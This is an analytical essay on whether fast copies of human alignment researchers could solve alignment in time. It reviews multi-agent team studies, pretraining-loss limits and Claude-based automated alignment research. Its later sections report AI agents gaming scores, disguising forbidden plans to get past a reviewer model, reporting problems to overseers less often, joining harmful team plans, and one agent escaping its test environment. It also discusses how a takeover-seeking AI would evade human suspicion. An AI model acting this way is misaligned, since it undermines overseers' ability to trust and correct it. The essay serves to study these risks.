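When copies never have to wait, making them faster adds more than running more of them. When they have to wait for experiments, the larger workforce gets more done if λ is 0.5, and the faster one does if λ is 0.2. A sensible owner would use fast copies for theory and slower, more numerous ones for work that often has to wait.

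### Research that has to happen in order

Soares argued in 2022 that much alignment research is limited by time rather than labour. In his simplified example, solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it forward by two years is fatal, even if it also completes the 900 person-years of divisible work, because the 25-year pieces would not be finished in time.

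Soares thinks that studying the mind of an existing AI is the easiest work to divide among people, because many researchers could each examine a different part. He thinks theory is the hardest to divide, because it depends on finding the right concepts, and later concepts often build on earlier ones. He compares this to Einstein's work on general relativity, which he thinks needed someone to withdraw for years and rethink the subject. This simplifies his view of the field, but he does expect the work that is hard to divide to be what holds alignment back.

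More copies don't shorten a 25-year piece of serial work, but faster ones might. At 100 times human speed, they would finish it in three months, or in six if 1% of the original 25 years was spent waiting for experiments. At ten times human speed, it would take two and a half years without any waiting. Soares's argument is much stronger against hiring more people or running more copies at human speed than against running fast copies. Faster thinking helps most with theory, which needs the fewest experiments.

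This reply works only if the 25 years consist of thinking that a fast copy can do. Soares gives another reason for the delay. He thinks a field often forms around slightly wrong concepts, which are then replaced by a new generation that has learned the techniques but is young enough to see the problem afresh. A field that needed three such replacements could hardly finish in five years. Copies of today's researchers might spend a subjective century defending the concepts they started with. Their owners could copy gifted students instead, but those copies would have to learn the subject from the beginning, which Byrnes thinks a frozen imitation cannot do.

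Trammell raises a similar concern about copies that all think alike. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers could eventually make AI researchers more varied than human researchers, since a network is easier to alter than a brain. Altering the network is less useful for imitations, which have to stay close to the people they copy, so their variety has to come from copying many different people.

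Soares has also complained that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled people don't finish in a quarter of the time. Each able newcomer tends to start a new line of research instead of speeding up an existing one. A commenter replied that this is less of a loss than it seems, because the best attempt is likely to be better when there are more of them. If each line of research has an independent 1% chance of success, 300 teams have a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. But the commenter agreed that each attempt may need a minimum amount of time. If every line of research takes 30 years at human speed, adding teams doesn't shorten the wait, while teams running 100 times faster could finish in under four months.

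*The Novelty Bottleneck* argues that AI agents speed up the use of existing knowledge but not exploration at the frontier, so people still have to supply whatever is new in a task. This may be right for ordinary assistants, but a faithful imitation of Alice would supply some of the novelty itself, to the extent that it can learn and have ideas as she does.

### Whether many beginners can do what none of them understands

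Yudkowsky's 2018 challenge to Christiano posed a harder case, in which no single worker has time to learn what the job requires. He imagined a clever worker that knows only basic arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day, but its owners shut it down when the day is over. He asked how any number of copies of this worker, working one after another or together, could invent Hessian-free optimization.

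Hessian-free optimization is a way of training neural networks. The slope of a network's error shows which way to change its weights, and the curvature shows how the slope itself will change along the way. The curvature of a network with a million weights consists of a trillion numbers (the Hessian), far too many to work with. The method avoids them by calculating how the slope changes in one chosen direction at a time:

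H v ≈ ( g(w + εv) − g(w) ) ÷ ε

Here w is the weights, g the slope, v the direction, H the Hessian and ε a very small number. So two calculations of the slope replace the trillion numbers.

Yudkowsky chose the example of Hessian-free optimization because no everyday comparison would explain it well enough. A beginner can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he thought nobody could use the method in a design, let alone invent it, without really understanding calculus. The copies might still succeed if each blindly carried out one step of a larger program that understood calculus. The thinking would then happen in the program, and the copies' good intentions would not affect it because none of them would know what the program was doing.

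Christiano wanted to settle this with experiments on simpler tasks, because machine learning at the time was far from able to invent new algorithms. He accepted that a group of short-lived copies could do no better than one person with as much time to think as necessary. But he believed that people, even with little time each, would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter.

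He had worked on the problem before. In 2016 he gave the example of a system that can't answer whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, but can state how much of each dissolves in a litre. Someone can ask it for the two amounts, 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, and compare them. He also described a case much like Yudkowsky's, in which people who have never seen calculus must write a good textbook on general relativity, with one day each. No individual would understand the theory, so the group would have to spread the understanding across many people and still write correct sentences, which he called a hard problem.

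Dai suggested that some abilities disappear when a task is divided. A translator who sees one word at a time can't use the feeling for language that only whole sentences bring out. Dai thought the ability to understand what people want might be lost in the same way. Christiano agreed that his scheme would lose some abilities this way, and hoped the system could make up for them by learning from outside sources.

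Copies of Alice would be in a much better position than Yudkowsky's beginners. They would start with everything she knows, and they could work for longer than a day if they kept imitating her accurately. Christiano's training method had a one-day limit because developers could not collect enough examples if each one took a person a month. Cohen's continuous recordings don't have this limit. But if Byrnes is right that a frozen network can't accumulate new concepts, each copy of Alice would be a beginner in any field that doesn't exist yet. A million copies would then have the same problem as Yudkowsky's beginners, except that they would start from her present knowledge instead of arithmetic.

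OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem shows what a large group of agents that start out as experts can do. OpenAI gave different groups different versions of the problem, including some asking for a proof and some for a disproof, and encouraged them to try varied approaches. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and used its coding agent Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. Ten thousand agents running for the full 88 hours would do about a century of work, and OpenAI's executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

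No agent in that run had worked for more than four days, and together they answered a question that had been open for about 90 years. That is encouraging for Christiano's side. But each agent already had most of the concepts it needed, and the model was not an imitation of a mathematician. OpenAI did not report what 100 or 1,000 agents would have achieved on the same problem, so nobody can calculate λ from the result. The agents sent about one message for every 48,000 tokens they wrote, which suggests that they mostly worked alone. After another 17 hours of work by a different model, a computer could check the finished proof. Such checks are rarely possible in alignment research.

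### What smaller experiments show about teams

More controlled studies show that the benefit of a team depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and organization. Teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent at financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent.

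All the systems in that study had the same total amount of computing power, so each member of a team had less of it for its own reasoning. An imitated workforce would get more computing power as it grew, so it might not do worse than one copy. It still wouldn't gain much from splitting up a task of the second kind. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse when a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of a task. Copies of an excellent researcher may therefore gain less from teamwork than copies of a mediocre one, although the study's statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in results.

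Zarov and colleagues tested whether their organizations of agents gained from teamwork or from extra computing power. With eight specialists, the model's score on a set of olympiad proofs rose from 23.8% to 39.0%. Across all the tasks, however, a single agent that wrote as much text as the whole organization got about four fifths of the improvement. Eight agents working separately, with a selector to choose the best answer, did about as well as the organization but took nearly twice as long. The main benefit of organizing the agents was speed, but teams gave no advantage on programming tasks.

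Their model had to learn to work in a team. Two other models scored lower in the same organization than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. During training, the agents began to appoint leaders and review one another's work more often. In two of three test scenarios, the training also made agents less likely to report problems to human overseers, though they still refused to take part in harmful actions. Imitations of experienced colleagues should already know how to work in a team, so developers could avoid a kind of outcome-based training that would make the copies less like the people they imitate.

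Open-ended research benefits less reliably from extra agents. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, an October 2026 study, ran four agents in parallel on four tasks. On a programming-contest problem, their best score was 21% higher than a single agent's, but it improved by only 1.2% over the second half of the budget. On a task to improve the training of a small language model, the extra agents brought no gain. Letting the agents communicate did not stop progress from slowing. Periodically clearing their working sessions helped more, and on one task the team that did this finished 15% ahead of the parallel agents. Starting fresh therefore has some advantages, even though a short-lived copy loses what it has learned.

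How agents share results also matters. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), teams of AI research agents tried to speed up small programs that run on GPUs. Teams that shared their experience and gave each member a specialized role produced programs that were 1.9% to 27.5% faster, measured by running time, than those produced by agents working independently. They also beat teams that shared everything without dividing the roles. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) likewise found that structure helps limit coordination overhead as a team grows. The number of pairs that might need to communicate rises from 45 among ten agents to about 50 million among 10,000.

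None of these experiments shows how a million copies would perform. *AIRA_2* (2026) fitted a formula for how AI research agents improve with more subagents and more time, and the formula matched the measurements closely. But it assumes that enough subagents would reach a perfect score, so its good fit at the sizes tested is no evidence against a ceiling like Trammell's. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) concluded that its results for groups of 4 and 16 agents on computer-security tasks did not establish a scaling law.

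### When nobody is responsible for the whole

A team can also overlook a problem that any one of its members would have dealt with alone. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues gave teams of Claude agents 12 business and programming tasks in which profit or performance conflicted with ethics. The teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics in every task. When a bank asked how to earn more from loans, a single agent refused to target vulnerable customers, while a team planned to find people in low-income areas and keep refinancing their debts. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations.

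Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In their main experiment, a team of AI agents, with one manager and eight coders, built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The researchers asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The agents could not meet both goals, because treating enough of the 28 sepsis patients among the 100 in the test would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

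With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. But greater ability did not always widen the gap. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

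Srinivasan and colleagues found that diffusion of responsibility was much of the problem in the sepsis task. Each coder worked on one part, so the team was less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap. In the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model.

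Neither a group chat nor peer review reliably helped, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work.

Faithful imitations of people would probably share this weakness, because people have it. Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea from research on human groups, including 1968 experiments on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. The weakness would matter a great deal in alignment research, where each copy might prove its own part of a safety argument and assume that another had checked how the parts fit together. Errors could also multiply, since Kim and colleagues estimated that agents working independently amplified mistakes 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked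 their work.

A team of Alices could appoint some of its members as safety leads, since they would understand the work as well as anyone. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested only teams of fewer than twenty agents. If each lead could oversee eight others, a million copies would need about seven levels of leads, and the top leads would depend on summaries of summaries. They could also inspect samples of the original work from any level, and fast copies would have more time for this than human managers do. But they would still have to recognise flaws that appeared only when they put the pieces together.

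## Whether good imitations would arrive before more dangerous AI

A million copies of Alice can't help if someone builds a dangerous AI before the first faithful copy exists. Yudkowsky and Dai both saw merit in imitation but doubted it would be ready in time.

### Why exact imitation may be harder than winning

In his 2018 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that building a program to beat Shuusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese master of the board game Go, is easier than building one that plays so much like him that a scholar can't tell the difference. The imitation has to choose the moves Shuusaku would have chosen, including his mistakes, while a program built to win only needs good moves.

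He also pointed out that a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because the person would need the calculator's abilities as well as their own. By the same reasoning, he thought an AI that could pass for a human under any questioning would probably have to be smarter than anyone alive. The first AI that could destroy the world might then arrive dangerously long before the first exact imitation.

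The history of games fits this order. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, more than twenty years before the first Maia networks. In Go, AlphaGo first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved by playing against itself, and beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Five years later, the networks that Jacob and colleagues reviewed, which only imitated masters, reached only the middle of the expert range.

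But games are unusually well suited to programs trained to win, because a program can practise millions of times and the result is always clear. Alignment research offers neither advantage, so programs trained to succeed at it may not get as far ahead of those that imitate people.

Yudkowsky's argument is also about exact imitation, which may be more than the plan needs. ALLIE plays about as well as the 1100-rated players it imitates, without having a master's skill. Yudkowsky said he would be fairly reassured by an imitation of Christiano whose only flaw was being 5 IQ points duller. He worried that nobody would know what the flaws were. An imitation that merely passed for Christiano in conversation could differ from him in any way that people can't detect.

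The arrival date therefore depends on how accurate the imitations need to be. Assuming that they are trustworthy hides part of the delay, because developers may need years of extra work to make an imitation accurate enough to deserve trust.

### What a dangerous AI would have to know about people

Dai had a different reason to expect imitations to come late. He thought developers would use a crude training method and a lot of computing power to produce a general AI, whose intelligence would then let it learn about people quickly. To make an imitation, they would have to use the crude method to train it directly on records of the person, which are expensive to collect. The general AI could also ignore whatever didn't matter for its task, while an imitation would have to reproduce people's odd biases and the memories that affect their decisions, because nobody knows which of these it can safely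 leave out.

Cohen replied that this compared a general AI with a predictor trained only on people. He said the same crude method could first produce a clever general predictor, which would then quickly learn to imitate a household. He also argued that an imitation only needs to predict what people do in the situations it will face, not capture everything about them. An agent choosing between plans also has to predict how people would react to the plans it rejects.

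His main argument was that an AI trying to take over the world would have to predict how people would respond to its moves and work out how to get around their suspicions. It would therefore need to understand the cleverest part of human behaviour, which an imitation also needs to understand. He accepted that a chess program needs no accurate model of people and that a self-driving car can manage with a coarse one.

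Suppose it takes h steps of training to learn to predict people and d more to learn to take over the world. If the careful team can train f times as fast as its reckless rival, it finishes first when

h ÷ f < h + d

This is true even if the teams are equally fast, although the margin may be small. Cohen thought d was much smaller than h. If h were ten years and d six months, two equally fast teams would finish only six months apart. With ten times the computing power, the careful team would finish in one year instead of ten.

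Dai granted for the time being that a takeover requires a model of human strategy, though he still thought an AI might be able to kill everyone without a very good one. He also pointed out that such an AI needs to know little about human values beyond that people would oppose its plans. A safe imitation has to get those values roughly right. If a dangerous AI needs only a twentieth of the training that a faithful imitation needs, the careful team must be more than 20 times as fast to finish first. Neither Dai nor Cohen had any way to measure the real fraction.

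Cohen's best answer to the values point was that an imitation can get values slightly wrong without being dangerous, which makes it easier to build. Dai's best argument may be the economic one, that a rival could profit from simpler AI earlier and start growing first. Cohen conceded this. If those profits doubled the rival's computing power every four months, a careful team that started with ten times as much and didn't grow would lose its lead in about 13 months.

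### How much delay each side could accept

Yudkowsky would accept a scheme that ran 20 times slower than its competitors, while Christiano thought a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal. Both rejected a millionfold slowdown. That figure came from one possible way of dealing with untrustworthy imitators, in which developers would train a million varied predictors, hoping at least one was honest, and check them against real people wherever their predictions differed. Christiano had several ideas for making this more efficient, but by then he was more hopeful about other methods.

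Such ratios are easier to judge as delays. Suppose the computing power available to a developer, allowing for better software, grows fourfold every year. Then a team whose imitations take ten times as much computing power to build as a dangerous AI has to wait

log(10) ÷ log(4) = 1.7 years

longer than it would to build the dangerous AI. A factor of 20 means a wait of 2.2 years, and a factor of a million means ten years. Yudkowsky expects several other groups to be able to build a world-ending AI about two years after the first group can. On these invented growth figures, a factor of 20 would use up all of that time, and a factor of ten would leave about four months for the imitations to do their work.

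A slowdown in running the imitations is worse, because it makes the research itself take longer. If 1,000 fast copies could do the necessary research in one year, 1,000 copies that ran ten times slower would need ten years. The team could make up for this by buying ten times as many chips, but only to the extent that the research can be divided among more copies.

### What had arrived by 2026

By 2026 the strongest AI systems combined prediction of human text with outcome-based reinforcement learning. Cohen was right that a general predictor could come first and then be adapted to particular tasks, since developers start from a base model when they build these systems. But AI also became profitable before anyone could copy a careful person faithfully, as Dai had predicted.

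OpenAI's models show how much training after pretraining can add. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss (the log loss of the base model) but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-4.5 scored only 137, even though it had a lower loss than o3 and so started from a better predictor of text.

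Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. He concludes that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to models that reason before answering.

An imitation might still achieve some of that progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that, within a few months of each other, developers began using more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and developers let them use more computing power when answering. An imitation could do the last two without being rewarded for results. Since the changes came together, it is hard to tell how much an imitation would lose without the reinforcement learning.

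Copies of particular people are much further behind. The digital twins that Wellyanto and colleagues reviewed predicted individuals' answers poorly, and their own impersonator only had to be convincing in short chats. Neither result suggests that anyone can yet copy Alice well enough to trust the copy with her work.

These results fit the view that superior ability comes first, but they are weak evidence that faithful imitation is inherently harder. These copies learned only from survey answers or messages, and developers have spent far more on making AI useful than on copying individuals. A fairer comparison would train an imitation on years of detailed recordings of one person at work, with comparable computing power.

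A test of an imitation would also have to allow for the person's own inconsistency. If Alice gives the same answer to a question 80% of the time when asked again a month later, a copy that matches her first answer 68% of the time does 85% as well as she does. The same correction applies to chess. Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human moves, but even a perfect imitation would often be wrong, because players choose different moves in the same position. The test would have to last for weeks, since small errors can build up during long tasks.

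### Whether prediction of human text is still improving

Better prediction could make good imitations arrive sooner. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI progress comes from training better predictors, and that other methods mostly apply the resulting intelligence.

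*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the log-perplexity OpenAI published is the average log loss per token, the same score developers use to train an imitation.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The data covered 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, tested on text from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means the typical (geometric average) probability assigned to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterwards.

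The change may be partly a recovery from earlier problems. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the recent pace may not last. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the graph's shape might come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the company admits it tested the models on a small amount of text.

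The text was also code, which newer models may predict better simply because developers train them on more of it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured perplexity on web text, code and miscellaneous data for 19 models whose weights anyone can download, and found that the three measurements were strongly correlated. That makes it more likely that OpenAI's models improved at predicting other text too, though Ivanov did not test those models.

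Even from a real improvement in predicting text, it is hard to tell how close anyone is to imitating Alice. The log loss is the sum of the text's unpredictability, which no model can remove, and the model's divergence from the people who wrote it. Nobody knows how large the unpredictability is for OpenAI's code. Suppose a model's loss falls from 1.00 to 0.85. If the text's unpredictability is 0.80, the divergence has fallen from 0.20 to 0.05, or by three quarters. If the unpredictability is 0.30, the divergence has fallen from 0.70 to 0.55, or by only about a fifth.

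The score is also an average over many programmers, and AI may have written some of the code. A model can lower its loss by learning which functions the company uses, without learning how any one programmer decides what to build. It could learn the habits of the whole staff, which no single employee knows, and still imitate each of them poorly. To show progress towards an imitation of Alice, developers would have to measure the loss on her new work, especially on her important decisions.

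Perplexity doesn't measure ability directly either. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, and it would be a very bad imitation of anyone who uses that letter, but it could be capable of anything else, including excellent research. A low loss is a more direct sign of good imitation than of good research, though the two have often improved together.

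### How agreed limits would change the dates

Pachocki published the figures partly because he wanted AI developers to agree on limits. As Kaplan (2026) describes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each laboratory would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI systems well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own loss figures in reply.

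On November 30 OpenAI's leaders went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

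Such limits could help with the weakest part of Cohen's argument, the requirement that the careful team stay ahead. OpenAI said that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A careful team that pauses alone loses some of its lead, but a shared limit also slows its rivals.

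But a limit on pretraining loss might delay imitations more than it delays more dangerous AI. A pure imitation gets all its ability from predicting people, so the limit would restrict it directly, while a system trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning could keep improving after it reached the limit. Developers might still train a permitted base model further on Alice's records, but they would start from a weaker predictor, so the imitation of her would probably be worse or arrive later.

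Kaplan's objections to using loss support the same conclusion. According to 凤凰网科技, he argues that loss doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, and that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Laboratories could also change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. The limit would also give them a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models behaving in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

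Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He fitted a formula that predicted 19 models' scores on a general capability index from their perplexity and release dates. At the same perplexity, scores rose by about 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best models of this kind overall. So if perplexity had stayed fixed, progress would have continued at about 52% of its normal speed (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

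If a dangerous AI would otherwise be three years away, a limit that took effect today and slowed progress to 52% of normal speed would put it almost six years away, with a confidence interval from four years to more than eight and a half. Ivanov isn't sure that his result applies to the leading closed models, especially if laboratories moved their effort from pretraining to other methods, which would shorten the delay. The extra time would also do little to help the imitators if the same limit stopped them from improving their predictions.

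Kaplan proposes that laboratories also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit on overall capability would restrict o3 before GPT-4.5. It would also suit imitations better than a limit on loss, because a single faithful copy of Alice shouldn't be much more capable than she is. A million fast copies of her might still exceed a limit on how much AI speeds up research, so the agreement would have to specify whether their safety work counts toward that limit.

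The careful team would gain most from an agreement that restricted outcome-based reinforcement learning but allowed better prediction of people, or that exempted systems shown to be faithful imitations. An exemption would need a reliable test of fidelity, because a laboratory could otherwise give an ordinary agent Alice's name and writing style. Without such an agreement, the imitators would face the harder of Wyeth's two scenarios, in which there is no pause and they have to improve themselves while less careful developers do the same.

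## What automated alignment research has achieved so far

Nobody has built a faithful copy of an alignment researcher, but in 2026 AI systems began to run alignment experiments largely by themselves. The best-documented of these systems are Claude models, which are trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Their successes show what research labour at roughly this level can do, but they don't show that imitation alone could supply it. Their failures are also uncertain evidence, because a copy of Alice might have judgement that Claude lacks, and it would not cheat if Alice is honest.

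### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment on a small version of a problem people will face when they have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. A weak model plays the part of the people. It shows a stronger model what it considers good answers, and the stronger model trains on them. In the worst case, the pupil ends up no better than its teacher. The measure of success was

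share of gap recovered = (pupil's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

where the best possible score is what the pupil reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the best possible score is 80% and the pupil gets 75%, the method has recovered three quarters of the gap.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97%. Each copy could run experiments, send its ideas to a server for scoring and read what the others had found. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of Claude's work. The result shows that a large amount of cheap, competent work can nearly solve a problem of this kind. It doesn't show that Claude was more productive per hour, because the two researchers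 put in only 112 hours if they worked eight hours a day.

The copies did best when each started from a different vague suggestion, such as looking inside the network or giving some training examples more weight. Without these suggestions they quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had. A workforce copied from one person might well have the same problem.

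The copies had developed their methods on chat data, and the methods were less reliable in other domains. The best one recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. The second best recovered 75% in mathematics but made programming worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a fundamental failure, because it tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method. But it also observes that the copies tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were given.

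Some of them cheated as well. One found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the pupil pick that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

### Correcting ten faults that benchmarks can measure

A larger study followed in August, when Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* gave Claude agents ten common faults to correct in small language models. These included deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly read the literature, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and submitted it for scoring.

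The researchers tried hard to stop the agents from gaming the score. The score was the geometric mean of results on three to five public benchmarks, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and they didn't know about one additional benchmark. Another copy of Claude read each program before it ran and rejected any that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. The researchers also threw out methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

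According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they usually helped in Petri too, a tool in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another over several turns.

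For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six researchers' methods closed 20% on average. This exaggerates Claude's lead, because it compares the best of about 150 attempts per run with the average of single attempts. Claude's best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

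The people also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as direct. They add that taking the highest of many noisy scores biases the result upwards. If 150 equally good methods were each measured with a standard error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. The hidden benchmark and the Petri audits are therefore better evidence than the headline scores.

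The check on general abilities was also fairly loose. The trained models followed instructions less well for all ten faults, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. These losses passed the check because the tests were too small to distinguish them from chance. A developer might reject a method that made a commercial model this much worse at following instructions.

Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as agents that didn't, across 30 runs of each. People's choice of benchmarks mattered a great deal, because methods that agents had tuned on only one benchmark did not generalise. Most of the agents' ideas came from published work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one known technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

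Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually the agent reran the same method to get a better score by chance, but in a few cases it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might succeed.

They also had a weaker system help align a stronger one, which is closer to what the bridge view needs. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general index of capability. The early version had been through some initial training but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could change the model only by writing training data. It tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, using about 2,400 examples. The released Opus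 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full process, closed 72%.

That is impressive for two and a half days' work. But Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced both figures, while Anthropic's process has to make a model safe for many different customer uses. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The capability gap between the two models was also tiny compared with the gaps that worry Yudkowsky.

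### How well AI chooses experiments

In both studies, the agents could try many bad ideas. That is harder when each experiment takes weeks, so it matters more to have what researchers call taste, a sense of which problems are worth solving, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the last two by giving AI systems eight new research tasks, including choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The systems designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, did the programming for all of them.

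Twenty-four experts did the same tasks with the same coding agent, and the best expert's attempt on each task was the standard. Everyone had 40 hours on one high-end chip. A system's score is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the time the system needed. A system that took 20 hours to match the expert's 40-hour result would score 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so it typically needed about 17 hours to match what the expert did in 40, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The model cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 0.07. Since December 2025, the best score has doubled about every three months.

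On this scale, a faithful copy of the best expert should score about 1. Opus 4.8, the model behind the August agents, scored 0.84, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to 1.78. So on this one skill, the August agents were roughly as good as good imitations would be, and the study's results don't seem to have depended on superhuman taste.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a Claude model sort 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by originality, from tuning a known recipe to inventing a component found nowhere in the literature. None counted as an invention, and a search of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts found none. This doesn't point to a weakness specific to AI, because the human experts didn't invent anything either. Of the humans' submissions, 20% tuned known recipes, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a part. Perhaps 40 hours on one chip isn't enough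 for an invention, or perhaps these tasks don't need one. The result therefore doesn't show whether imitations could have the kind of idea Soares thinks alignment requires.

The tasks have clear scores, which real research often lacks. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and told each system only that a score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts never tried the harder version, so they might have done worse on it too.

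In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, people kept one advantage over Claude Fable 5.1. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied from run to run and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, while the model rarely repeated an experiment. A habit of trusting lucky results could be harmful in alignment research, but a copy of a careful scientist shouldn't have it.

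### Whether AI speeds up a whole laboratory

Doing well at separate tasks doesn't guarantee that an organisation will move faster. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The Chinese technology site Huxiu reports that by September AI was writing 91.3% of DeepMind's code changes, but only 11.9% of completed changes took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the rest, people had to set the direction, correct the AI repeatedly or rewrite important parts.

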